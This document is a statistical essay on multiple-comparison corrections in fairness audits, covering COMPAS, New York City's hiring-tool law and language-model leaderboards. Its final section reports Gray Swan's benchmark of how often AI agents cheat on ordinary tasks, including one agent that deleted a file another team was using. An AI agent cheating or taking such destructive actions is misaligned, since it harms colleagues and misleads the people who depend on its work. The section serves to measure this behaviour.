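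Because the differences carry no information about the disparity, they raise an alert for 5% of acceptable groups by chance, however large the sample. For a group exactly at the tolerance, the basic version raises an alert about 9% of the time and the more sensitive version 12.6% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08). A plain one-sided test at the 12.6% level would match the higher rate. By the paper's formulas, that test would detect a violation 2 standard errors above the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the more sensitive version. It would also raise almost no alerts for groups well within the tolerance. Accepting a higher error rate when screening makes sense, but in large samples, lowering the critical value seems a better way to do it than this method.

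Combining the screening tests with Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does not fix them, and Tang and colleagues don't claim it does. The table shows the chance of at least one false flag among the 26 groups when none violated the tolerance, with normally distributed measurements and a limit of 5%.

| True disparity in every group | Test for violations | Screening test | More sensitive screening test |
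|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 1% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.25 (the tolerance) | 5% | 27% | 90% |

When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, the more sensitive version found 58% of them, compared with 19% for the violation test. On average, 16% of the more sensitive version's flags were false, compared with 4% of the violation test's.

### A larger bound from the same scores

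Tang and colleagues also audited COMPAS. Their violation test gives a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points for the predictive-value gap between Black and white defendants. The audit would declare a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points. They present this bound as a stronger result than Cherian and Candès's bound of 1.87.

The larger bound appears to come from leaving out a source of uncertainty. Their theory requires the error in the reference value to be negligible, but the reference here is the predictive value for white defendants, which is 59.1% in the first table and is based on only 854 people. The estimated gap is 3.84 points. Using only the standard error for Black defendants, 1.04 points, the lower bound is 3.84 − 1.28 × 1.04 = 2.51, the published figure. The sample size they report, 2,174, also matches the number of Black defendants with high scores, although they describe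 it as covering both races. If we include the uncertainty for white defendants, the standard error is 1.98 points and the bound drops to 1.31, so even a tolerance of 1.5 points would prevent a declaration. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap recomputes the reference value in every repetition and so includes its uncertainty, as the score contributions in multiple marginal models would.

For smaller groups, Tang and colleagues found the same pattern as the earlier audit. The predictive value for Black men under 25 was at least 7.95 points above the white reference value, and for white women under 25 it was at least 15.42 points below the overall average. They computed each bound separately at 90% confidence, so that confidence level does not apply to the bounds jointly or to a group picked out because its result is the most striking.

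This matters more for some groups than others. Among white women over 45, only 27 had high scores, and the published bound puts their predictive value at least 12.06 points below average. That bound implies an estimate about 24 points below average with a standard error of about 9. Bonferroni's correction for 58 groups would raise the multiplier from 1.28 to 2.92, and the bound would no longer rule out an average predictive value.

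## New York City's hiring-tool audits: a list of comparisons fixed by law

New York City law specifies which groups an audit of software that screens job applicants must compare, whereas the COMPAS auditors chose their own. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, employers and employment agencies may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

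### What the audit must contain

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects applicants, the auditor computes each category's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. If a tool gives scores, the auditor computes a scoring rate, the share of the category's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. Each rate then becomes an impact ratio:

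impact ratio = rate of the category / rate of the category with the highest rate.

The auditor does this separately for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. This gives 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition because the highest category in each table is compared with itself. The auditor excludes applicants of unknown sex or race from the calculation but must report how many there were. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and rate.

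The law sets no pass mark. According to the department's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to take any specific action whatever the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department also "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance", yet the rule lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". This wording is confused, because significance is a property of a result, and a large audit of a fair tool should usually find nothing significant. The department presumably means an audit with enough data to detect a disparity.

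Readers often judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the rule sets a tolerance of 0.8 on the ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination and that the federal agency in charge of employment discrimination calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

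### Enforcement up to late 2026

The department began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged its enforcement ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes.

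The law was still in force in August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. In October the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was stressing the enforcement of existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement. Its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) cites the department's larger budget and new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

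None of this pressure addresses whether differences between groups arose by chance. An employer can comply fully by publishing 23 ratios without confidence intervals. But the department describes its requirements as a minimum, so an auditor is free to add them.

### The standard error of an impact ratio

The shared critical value from the AVERROES trial suits the law's list of categories because every auditor knows the categories before seeing any results, and because the categories are nested. One unlucky decision about a Black woman affects the rates for women, for Black people and for Black women.

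To apply the method, an auditor needs each applicant's score contribution. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself has a skewed distribution in small samples. Suppose category *j* has *n*ⱼ applicants, of whom the tool selected *x*ⱼ, giving an estimated rate of p̂ⱼ = *x*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ. One applicant moves this rate by (*y* − p̂ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ, where *y* is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one. A small change in a rate changes its logarithm by the change divided by the rate, so the contribution to log p̂ⱼ is (*y* − p̂ⱼ)/(*n*ⱼp̂ⱼ). This simplifies to

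- 1/*x*ⱼ − 1/*n*ⱼ for a selected applicant
- −1/*n*ⱼ for a rejected applicant.

Applicants in the reference category *r* make the same kind of contribution with the opposite sign, because their rate is in the denominator. If the two categories don't overlap, adding up the squared contributions gives

SE² = (1/*x*ⱼ − 1/*n*ⱼ) + (1/*x*ᵣ − 1/*n*ᵣ).

Scoring rates depend on the sample median, which is itself an estimate, and this adds a further term to each contribution. The term is zero when both categories have the same distribution of scores.

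The rule illustrates the calculations with an invented set of about 2,570 applicants. White men have the highest selection rate of the 14 combined categories, and these are two of the others:

| Category | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for this ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 1.00 | – |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

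The four-fifths rule measures the size of a disparity but doesn't account for how much data supports it. In the example, Native American women are the only category that fails the rule, and Black men just pass. Yet the statistical evidence of a disparity is stronger for Black men, whose result is 2.4 standard errors below equality. The result for Native American women is only 0.8 standard errors below, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

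The contributions also give the correlations between comparisons. The ratio of Black to white applicants and the ratio of Black women to white men have a correlation of 0.67, because everyone in the second comparison is also in the first. The correlation is weaker when two comparisons share only their reference group. For example, it is 0.25 when the auditor compares Black men and Black women separately with white men.

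Nested tables also let a reader check whether the totals agree, and in the official example they don't. The race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, but the combined table lists 395, of whom it selected 172. The impact ratio is 0.97 using the race table's numbers and 0.84 using the combined table's.

### When the data choose the reference group

The rule makes the reference category whichever one has the highest observed rate, although so far we have treated white men as the reference, as if someone had chosen them in advance. The law therefore fixes the categories, but which comparisons the auditor makes depends on the results.

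Suppose a tool has the same true selection rate, 0.30, for two groups of 100 applicants each. The log ratio of their observed rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7/30), or 0.216. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, about one standard error below zero. If the auditor chooses the reference in advance, the other group's rate falls below four-fifths of the reference group's rate in about 15% of audits. Under the city's rule, the reference is whichever group has the higher observed rate, so a large gap in either direction counts and the share doubles to about 30%. The median reported ratio is 0.86, although the true ratio is 1.

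The problem grows with the number of groups, because the highest of many rates is likely to be high, and the lowest low, partly by luck. If seven groups of 100 applicants all had the same true rate, about 95% of audits would report at least one ratio below 0.8. Keeping that share to 5% would take about 360 applicants per group with two groups, about 820 with seven and about 1,050 with fourteen.

An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this. If an auditor tests the lowest of seven equal groups against the highest at the two-sided 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 44%. The auditor runs only one test, but picks it from 21 possible pairs.

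Multiple marginal models can't fix the problem if the auditor enters the reported ratios directly, because the method needs estimates that depend smoothly on averages. When two groups are tied for the highest true rate, the reference group switches between them from sample to sample, so the reported ratio does not approach a normal distribution even as the sample grows. A bootstrap that resamples applicants has the same weakness.

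Very small groups make the problem worse, because their rates vary most. In the combined table of the rule's second invented example, which has 168 applicants, two categories tie for the highest scoring rate, at 75%. One of them, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, has only four applicants. Asian women, with 3 of 12 above the median, have an impact ratio of 0.33. If one of the three Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men above the median had scored below it, that category's rate would have dropped from joint highest to an average 50%.

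### Covering every pair, or comparing with the best

One remedy is to include every pair of categories in the family before seeing the results. The family then contains every comparison with the highest-rate category, whichever category that turns out to be. The auditor computes one column of score contributions per category and subtracts one column from another to get the contributions for any pair. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and the auditor uses its two-sided form because either category in a pair could have the higher rate.

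The family grows from 20 comparisons with fixed references to 113, made up of one pair of sexes, 21 pairs of racial categories and 91 pairs of the 14 combinations. For the 91 pairs, the critical value is at most 3.35, compared with 3.46 for Bonferroni. The interval for Black men then runs from 0.59 to 1.09, so the example does not prove that the tool selects them less often than white men. For Native American women, the interval is 0.29 to 2.11.

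An auditor who wants to certify that no group does badly can do better with multiple comparisons with the best, a method the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s. It compares each group only with the group whose true rate is highest. With seven groups, only six comparisons involve that group. The auditor doesn't know which group it is, so they compute a lower bound for each group's ratio against every other group and report the lowest. Whichever group is truly best, the bounds against it all hold at once with 95% probability, and the reported bounds are no higher, so they hold too. With seven groups of equal size, this requires a critical value of 2.29, compared with 2.95 for all 21 pairs.

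We can apply this to the racial categories in the rule's first example, using Bonferroni's slightly stricter value of 2.39 because the groups differ in size. Black applicants' selection rate is at least 0.72 times that of white applicants. But the 41 Native American applicants may have the highest true rate, and the lower bound on Black applicants' rate relative to theirs is only 0.64, so the bound to report is 0.64. If the auditor leaves out the Native American category, which has 1.6% of the data, the reported bound rises to 0.72. The exclusion rule is useful here, provided the auditor applies it because of the category's size and not its result. Neither bound is high enough to show that the ratio is at least 0.8.

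The method can also show that a group does not have the highest rate. The rate for Black applicants is 2.5 standard errors below the rate for white applicants. This exceeds the method's threshold of 2.39, so the auditor can conclude that Black applicants do not have the highest rate, but it is below the 2.95 needed to show a difference between the two groups when comparing all pairs. The method can't show that a group's ratio is below 0.8, because its upper bounds never fall below 1. An auditor who wants to show a violation of the four-fifths rule still needs intervals for all pairs.

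A simpler option is to name a reference category in advance, such as the largest, and publish ratios against it alongside the ones the city requires. This keeps the family at 20 comparisons. But the largest category may not be the most favoured, so a group could do badly compared with the most favoured category and still look fine compared with the reference.

### How many applicants an audit needs

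How large must a group be for an audit to notice that its true impact ratio is 0.8? Suppose the auditor compares two groups of equal size *n*, with true selection rates of 30% and 24%. The squared standard error of the log ratio is (0.7/0.3 + 0.76/0.24)/*n*, or 5.5/*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true log ratio must be 0.84 standard errors further from zero than the critical value *c*, which gives

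*n* = 5.5 × (*c* + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)².

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for rates of 50% and 40%, which are more typical of scoring tools because half of all applicants score above the median.

| Comparisons covered | Critical value | Group size, 30% and 24% | Group size, 50% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, named in advance | 1.96 | 870 | 390 |
| All pairs of 7 categories | 2.95 | 1,590 | 720 |
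| All pairs of 14 categories | 3.35 | 1,940 | 880 |
| All 113 pairs, Bonferroni | 3.51 | 2,100 | 950 |

Covering all pairs of the 14 categories more than doubles the required sample size. These sample sizes are for detecting any difference between two groups' rates. Showing that the ratio of the rates is below 0.8 takes a larger sample, and an impractically large one if the true ratio is 0.79. If the true rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6, the auditor needs about 650 people in each group to show that the ratio is below 0.8 for a single pair, and about 1,470 when covering all pairs.

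Most categories in the rule's first example are far smaller. The next table shows the chance of detecting a difference if the tool truly selected each category at four-fifths of white men's rate.

| Category | Applicants | One comparison | All pairs of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 385 | 83% | 33% |
| Black women | 164 | 58% | 12% |
| Women of two or more races | 98 | 41% | 5% |
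| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 18% | 1% |
| Native American women | 17 | 12% | 0.5% |

An audit that raises no alarm about Native American women therefore provides almost no information about how the tool treats them. Even without any adjustment, it would miss a disparity of this size about seven times out of eight. The interval of 0.44 to 1.40 shows this uncertainty far better than the word "pass", because it ranges from severe discrimination to a clear advantage.

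The rule allows auditors to pool several years or employers to get larger groups. But employers differ in how selective they are and who applies to them, so a pooled ratio can show a disparity that no single employer has, or hide one. Someone who applied for several jobs also appears several times. Because the method requires independent cases, the auditor should add up each person's contributions before squaring.

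The 2% rule is a poor guide to which categories have enough data, because it depends on a category's share of the data and not its size. A minimum number of applicants would have worked better. In the example with 168 applicants, the category of four men makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't exclude it. The hospital system NYU Langone told the city that it had received 368,536 applications in one year, in a comment published with the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An auditor of a tool with that much data could exclude a category of 7,370 applications, which is enough for a precise ratio even after adjusting for all 113 pairs. Two companies, Holistic AI and retrain.ai, raised the problem of small samples in comments on the same draft.

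### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits in this collection. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

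At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from the tables by race or by combined category, and none from the tables by sex, which have only two groups and usually the most people in each. This is compatible with an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. If each of 20 independent ratios has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit has a 56% chance of containing at least one. The samples differ and the ratios in an audit are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. The 53% figure doesn't show how many tools are unfair, because audits with many small groups would often produce a low ratio by chance.

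In practice, auditors did not always use the group with the highest rate as the reference. About 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of aggregating results sometimes made a lower-rate group the reference. Another audit apparently used the highest-rate group among those with more than 2% of the data. This keeps tiny groups from becoming the reference, but the choice still depends on the data.

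The law also lets auditors choose many of the inputs to the calculation. They can pool employers or limit the time period, and some reports gave results for the same tool at several score thresholds. An auditor who tried several such choices and published the most favourable result would invalidate any adjustment based on the 23 categories alone. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports from different employers, apparently from the same underlying analyses, so the 116 audits are not all independent evidence. Of the reports, 16% used test data, in at least one case with applicant scores from a random number generator. An audit of random scores would find only chance differences, however the tool treats real applicants.

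Missing data was a larger source of uncertainty than chance in many audits. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and several audits had far more of these applicants than ones with known categories. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the missing applicants belonged to the category in question. If *x* applicants are missing, the category's selection rate must lie between

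selected / (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*).

With the other groups' rates held constant, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of categories as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The rule's first example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. Because of them, the ratio of Black applicants' selection rate to white applicants' could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.96. The department forbids auditors to infer people's race or sex, so the most direct way to narrow the range of 0.51 to 1.27 is to get more applicants to disclose them. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of applicants who don't disclose them. If the tool selected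 110 of those 250, for example, the range for Black applicants would narrow to between 0.62 (if only the 140 rejected applicants were Black) and 1.08 (if only the 110 selected ones were).

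## Language-model benchmarks: many models scored on the same questions

Every model on a benchmark answers the same questions. The cases in the audit data are questions instead of people, and the auditor compares models instead of groups. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for such comparisons and reanalyzes nine models' published scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. MMLU is old and current models are much stronger than these nine, so the example is useful for its method, not its ranking.

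### Nine models, 36 comparisons

| Model | Accuracy | Lead over the next model (points) | Adjusted p-value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B | 87.3% | 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 1.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.6% | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 82.6% | 5.7 | 0.0036 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.9% | 6.2 | 0.0036 |
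| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7% | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.4% | – | – |

The table shows eight gaps between neighbouring models, but the scores determined which models were neighbours. The family therefore has to include all 36 pairs, and Chandrahas applies Holm's procedure to all of them. Three of the eight gaps are not significant, and all three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The other 33 pairs are significant and come first in the procedure, so the smallest unadjusted p-value among the remaining three, about 0.022, is multiplied by 3. The other two gaps get the same adjusted value because Holm's procedure never gives a weaker result a smaller adjusted p-value than a stronger one.

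The value of 0.0036 also reflects the number of shuffles in the test. Each test shuffles answers between two models and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001, and multiplying it by 36 gives 0.0036. An auditor with 36 comparisons needs at least 719 shuffles for any result to reach 0.05 at Holm's first step.

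The public data contain each model's accuracy but not which questions it got right, so Chandrahas had to test the models as if each had answered a different set of questions. He points out that three is therefore an upper bound on the number of "ties". The bound is probably loose, because a correlation of only 0.1 between the models' answers would shrink the standard errors by 5%, enough to make all three gaps significant. It also assumes that the questions are independent, which may not hold because MMLU groups them by subject.

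### How shared questions sharpen a comparison

Some questions are hard for every model. A benchmark that happens to contain many of them lowers all the scores together, which hardly affects the differences between models. If σ² is the variance of a model's score on one question, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores across *n* questions, then

variance of (A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n*.

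The correlation ρ between two models' results would be zero if they answered separate sets of questions. Suppose instead that they answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700, only A is right on 100, only B is right on 80, and both are wrong on 120, so A leads by 2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.82 points. The paired standard error, calculated from the difference on each question, is 1.34 points. It is smaller because ρ is 0.46, with the models disagreeing on only 180 questions.

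Multiple marginal models do this without further work. As with the hiring categories, the auditor computes one column of score contributions per model and subtracts B's column from A's, which cancels the shared difficulty.

### How the pairs are correlated with each other

The comparisons of A with B and of A with C both depend on A's luck with the questions. If all three models' scores have variance σ² and every pair of models has correlation ρ, the covariance of the two differences on one question is

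cov(A − B, A − C) = var(A) − cov(A, C) − cov(A, B) + cov(B, C)
= σ² − ρσ² − ρσ² + ρσ² = σ²(1 − ρ).

Each difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the correlation is σ²(1 − ρ) / [2σ²(1 − ρ)] = 0.5, which does not depend on ρ. By the same algebra, A − B and C − D have a correlation of zero. These correlations determine the maximum statistic for the whole ranking, so under these assumptions shared difficulty narrows the intervals by reducing the standard errors, without changing the critical value.

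| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni | Maximum statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, named in advance, against 8 others | 8 | 2.73 | 2.65 |
| All pairs of 9 models | 36 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| All pairs of 20 models | 190 | 3.65 | 3.54 |

For nine models, the shared critical value shortens the intervals by 3% compared with Bonferroni. Pairing shortened the interval in the 1,000-question example by 26%, so an auditor who has the models' answers to individual questions should prioritize pairing.

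Correlations differ between pairs of real models, and versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If B and C have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.4 with A, the comparisons A − B and A − C have a correlation of 0.83 and are almost the same test. The score contributions reflect this correlation, which lowers the critical value.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at 5% without adjustment raised at least one false alarm in 19.2% of simulations, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The rate is lower because the pairs share models. The paper links it instead to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but the derivation above shows that any other correlation would give the same rate, about 20%.

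### Clustered questions and repeated answers

The covariance formula in multiple marginal models assumes independent cases. Benchmarks often break that assumption, because several questions may refer to one passage, or the evaluator may sample several answers to each question. Ristl and colleagues solved the same problem for medical data with repeated measurements. They fit each marginal model with generalised estimating equations, which allow for dependence within a patient, and sum each patient's contributions before taking any squares or products, so only the patients need to be independent of each other.

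Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 600 of the 1,000 answers right. Each right answer raises the estimated accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, and each wrong one lowers it by 0.06.

| Result on a question | Number of questions | Summed contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five right | 100 | +0.20 |
| Three right | 20 | 0 |
| Two right | 20 | −0.10 |
| None right | 60 | −0.30 |

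Squaring the 1,000 separate contributions and adding them up gives 2.4, so the standard error appears to be 1.55 points. Squaring the 200 sums and adding those up gives 9.6 and a standard error of 3.10 points, twice as large. With the smaller standard error, a test meant to have a 5% error rate would raise a false alarm about a third of the time. Adjusting for multiple comparisons can't fix this, because the shared critical value is a number of standard errors, and each standard error is half as large as it should be.

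The example also shows that repeating questions improves precision only slightly. One answer per question would give a standard error of 3.46 points, and 800 further answers to the same questions reduced it by only a tenth, much less than new questions would have.

Questions about a common passage work the same way. For clusters of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (cluster size − 1) × the correlation within a cluster. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the standard error is 1.7 times the naive one. In simulations with 250 clusters, Mandujano Reyes found that the true standard error was about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one as the clusters became larger or the questions within them more alike. He notes that Evan Miller, whose 2024 paper supplied the clustered standard-error formula, found ratios up to 3 on real benchmarks.

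The maximum test can raise too many false alarms when there are few clusters. With 40 patients, two to four measurements each and up to 12 endpoints, the unadjusted test of Ristl and colleagues raised false alarms in up to 10% of simulations instead of 5%. To control the error, they had to both correct a bias in the covariance estimate and replace the normal distribution with a t distribution. The degrees of freedom depend on the number of clusters, not observations, so the 1,489 measured locations from 18 patients in their retina study left only 15 degrees of freedom. Even so, using the correlations lowered the adjusted p-value for one association from 0.071 with Holm's procedure to 0.036 with a stepwise version of the maximum test.

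### The random-effects alternative

Mandujano Reyes prefers one joint model to many marginal ones. It describes the score of a model on a question as

score = overall mean + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + noise,

where the cluster and question effects are random and all the models share them. The paper applies this to six small models, with accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1%, on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The questions fall into 14 subjects.

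Leaving out the question effect gave the difference between two models a standard error of 1.57 points, almost as large as if the models had answered separate questions. Including the effect reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple paired differences. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before any adjustment, and three of them remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction of the paired tests.

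The joint model confirmed only two of those three. The third pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes concludes that a borderline ranking can depend on which of two defensible models the analyst chooses. Here it also depends on the choice of correction. Holm's procedure would confirm the pair, because it compares the third-smallest p-value with 0.05/13, or 0.0038. The maximum statistic would too, because the result lies 2.93 standard errors from zero, above the critical value of 2.85 for all pairs of six equally correlated models.

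The joint model has a more serious weakness when questions are clustered by subject. It gives every language model the same subject effect, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. It has no term for a language model that is unusually good at law and unusually bad at chemistry. If such strengths exist, the differences between two language models are correlated across questions in the same subject, and the standard error of 1.30 is too small for a claim about new subjects. Adding a random effect for each combination of language model and subject would fix this. Summing score contributions by subject also accounts for the correlation without assuming its form, although 14 subjects are few for that method.

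He also recommends an overall test of whether any models differ before testing pairs. But an overall test on its own gives only weak control, so the protection has to come from adjusting the pairwise tests. With that adjustment, the overall test is optional.

### Intervals for ranks

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know a model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, derive an interval for that rank from the pairwise tests. If rank 1 is best, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

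In the MMLU example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each have a rank interval of 1–2, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 each have 5–6, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B each have 8–9. The other three models have a single rank each. If the pairwise tests control the familywise error rate across all pairs, there is a 95% probability that all these intervals contain the true ranks. The intervals then remain valid for a model picked after seeing the results, such as the top one. Adjusting only for one model's comparisons gives a narrower interval, but it is valid only if that model was chosen in advance. With 15 models, the first threshold in Holm's procedure is 2.91 standard errors for one model's interval and 3.49 for all the intervals together.

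Resampling the questions and recording how often each model comes first fails when models are tied, though it looks simpler than pairwise testing. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties and 66% with them. Intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases. When models are tied, the slightest difference in their sample scores changes their ranks, and the bootstrap treats that chance difference as real. The impact ratios in New York have the same problem, because the reference group switches between groups with equal rates.

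The choice of what counts as a case matters even more than the correction. Neuhof and Benjamini used public data on which MMLU questions 15 models got right under 100 wordings of the prompt, and sampled 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. If each of the 570,000 answers per model is a case, every model gets a single rank. If each subject is a case, the intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth from the top. The average differences between models are the same in both analyses, but the first supports a ranking on exactly these questions and prompts, while the second supports a ranking on subjects like these. Treating prompts as the cases also gave nearly unique ranks, even with only 57 prompts, so the models' order depends much more on the subject than on the wording.

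A large benchmark can also make differences between models statistically significant even when they are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin, such as 2 points, which works like the tolerance in a fairness audit. With a 2-point margin, only the two largest gaps between neighbours in the nine-model table, 5.7 and 6.2 points, would be significant.

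Someone choosing a model for a new task needs a still wider interval, because the model's rank on that task may differ from its average rank, even if the average is known precisely. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* computes a rank interval on each existing task, then takes low and high quantiles of the intervals' end points. The guaranteed coverage is 100% minus the errors allowed at the two stages. In an application to 44 models on 51 tabular datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini allow 5% at the first stage and 50% at the second, so the guaranteed coverage is only 45%. None of these intervals accounts for developers deciding what to submit after seeing earlier scores, which can happen on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena.

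### When a model grades the answers

Many benchmarks have no answer key and use a language model as the judge. The judge's errors can follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, which affects every question in the same direction. An error that raises all models' scores equally cancels in the differences. One that favours a particular model does not:

measured difference = true difference + difference in the judge's bias + sampling error.

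Only the last term, the sampling error, shrinks as the benchmark grows. Suppose the judge favours A by 2 points when the two models are equally good. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.34 points, so the bias is 1.5 standard errors and will often go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the bias is 4.7 standard errors, far above the critical value of 3.10 for nine models. A multiplicity correction limits false alarms from sampling error but doesn't remove the bias, so adding questions makes a false alarm more likely.

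*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. Six models scored each essay, and their average score agreed with trained human raters well enough to count as "substantial agreement" (weighted kappa = 0.66). The models' scores differed between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics remained significant after Holm's correction. The human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Using six models didn't help because they erred in the same direction.

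A judge's agreement with humans is a poor safeguard against false alarms. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false alarms were most common when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge's bias is easier to detect when its scores have little random noise, and the bias then appears in the test results as an effect. With yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced false alarms, but the false alarm rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

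The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the answers. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines the two kinds of score:

corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (human − judge) over the graded sample.

The second term estimates the bias, and its uncertainty widens the interval. To compare models, people must grade every model's answers to the same sampled questions. The correction gave a p-value of 0.31 on the essays. Across 300 random selections of 30 essays per topic for human grading, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

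Corrected scores contain much less information than their number suggests. Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human grades as

human grades / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human grades / all answers)),

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge and the humans. With 30 human grades, 300 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47. Even with unlimited judge scores it could not exceed 50. An auditor can still use the shared critical value, provided each question's score contribution includes its part in the correction.

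### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using.

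Gray Swan's overview gives rates without confidence intervals. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists several more. We can estimate standard errors from the rates alone. The third column treats the 125 runs (25 × 5) as independent. The fourth gives the largest possible standard error with 25 independent scenarios, reached when a model either always or never cheats in each scenario.

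| Model | Cheating rate | Standard error, 125 independent runs | Largest standard error, 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 3.5 | 7.8 |
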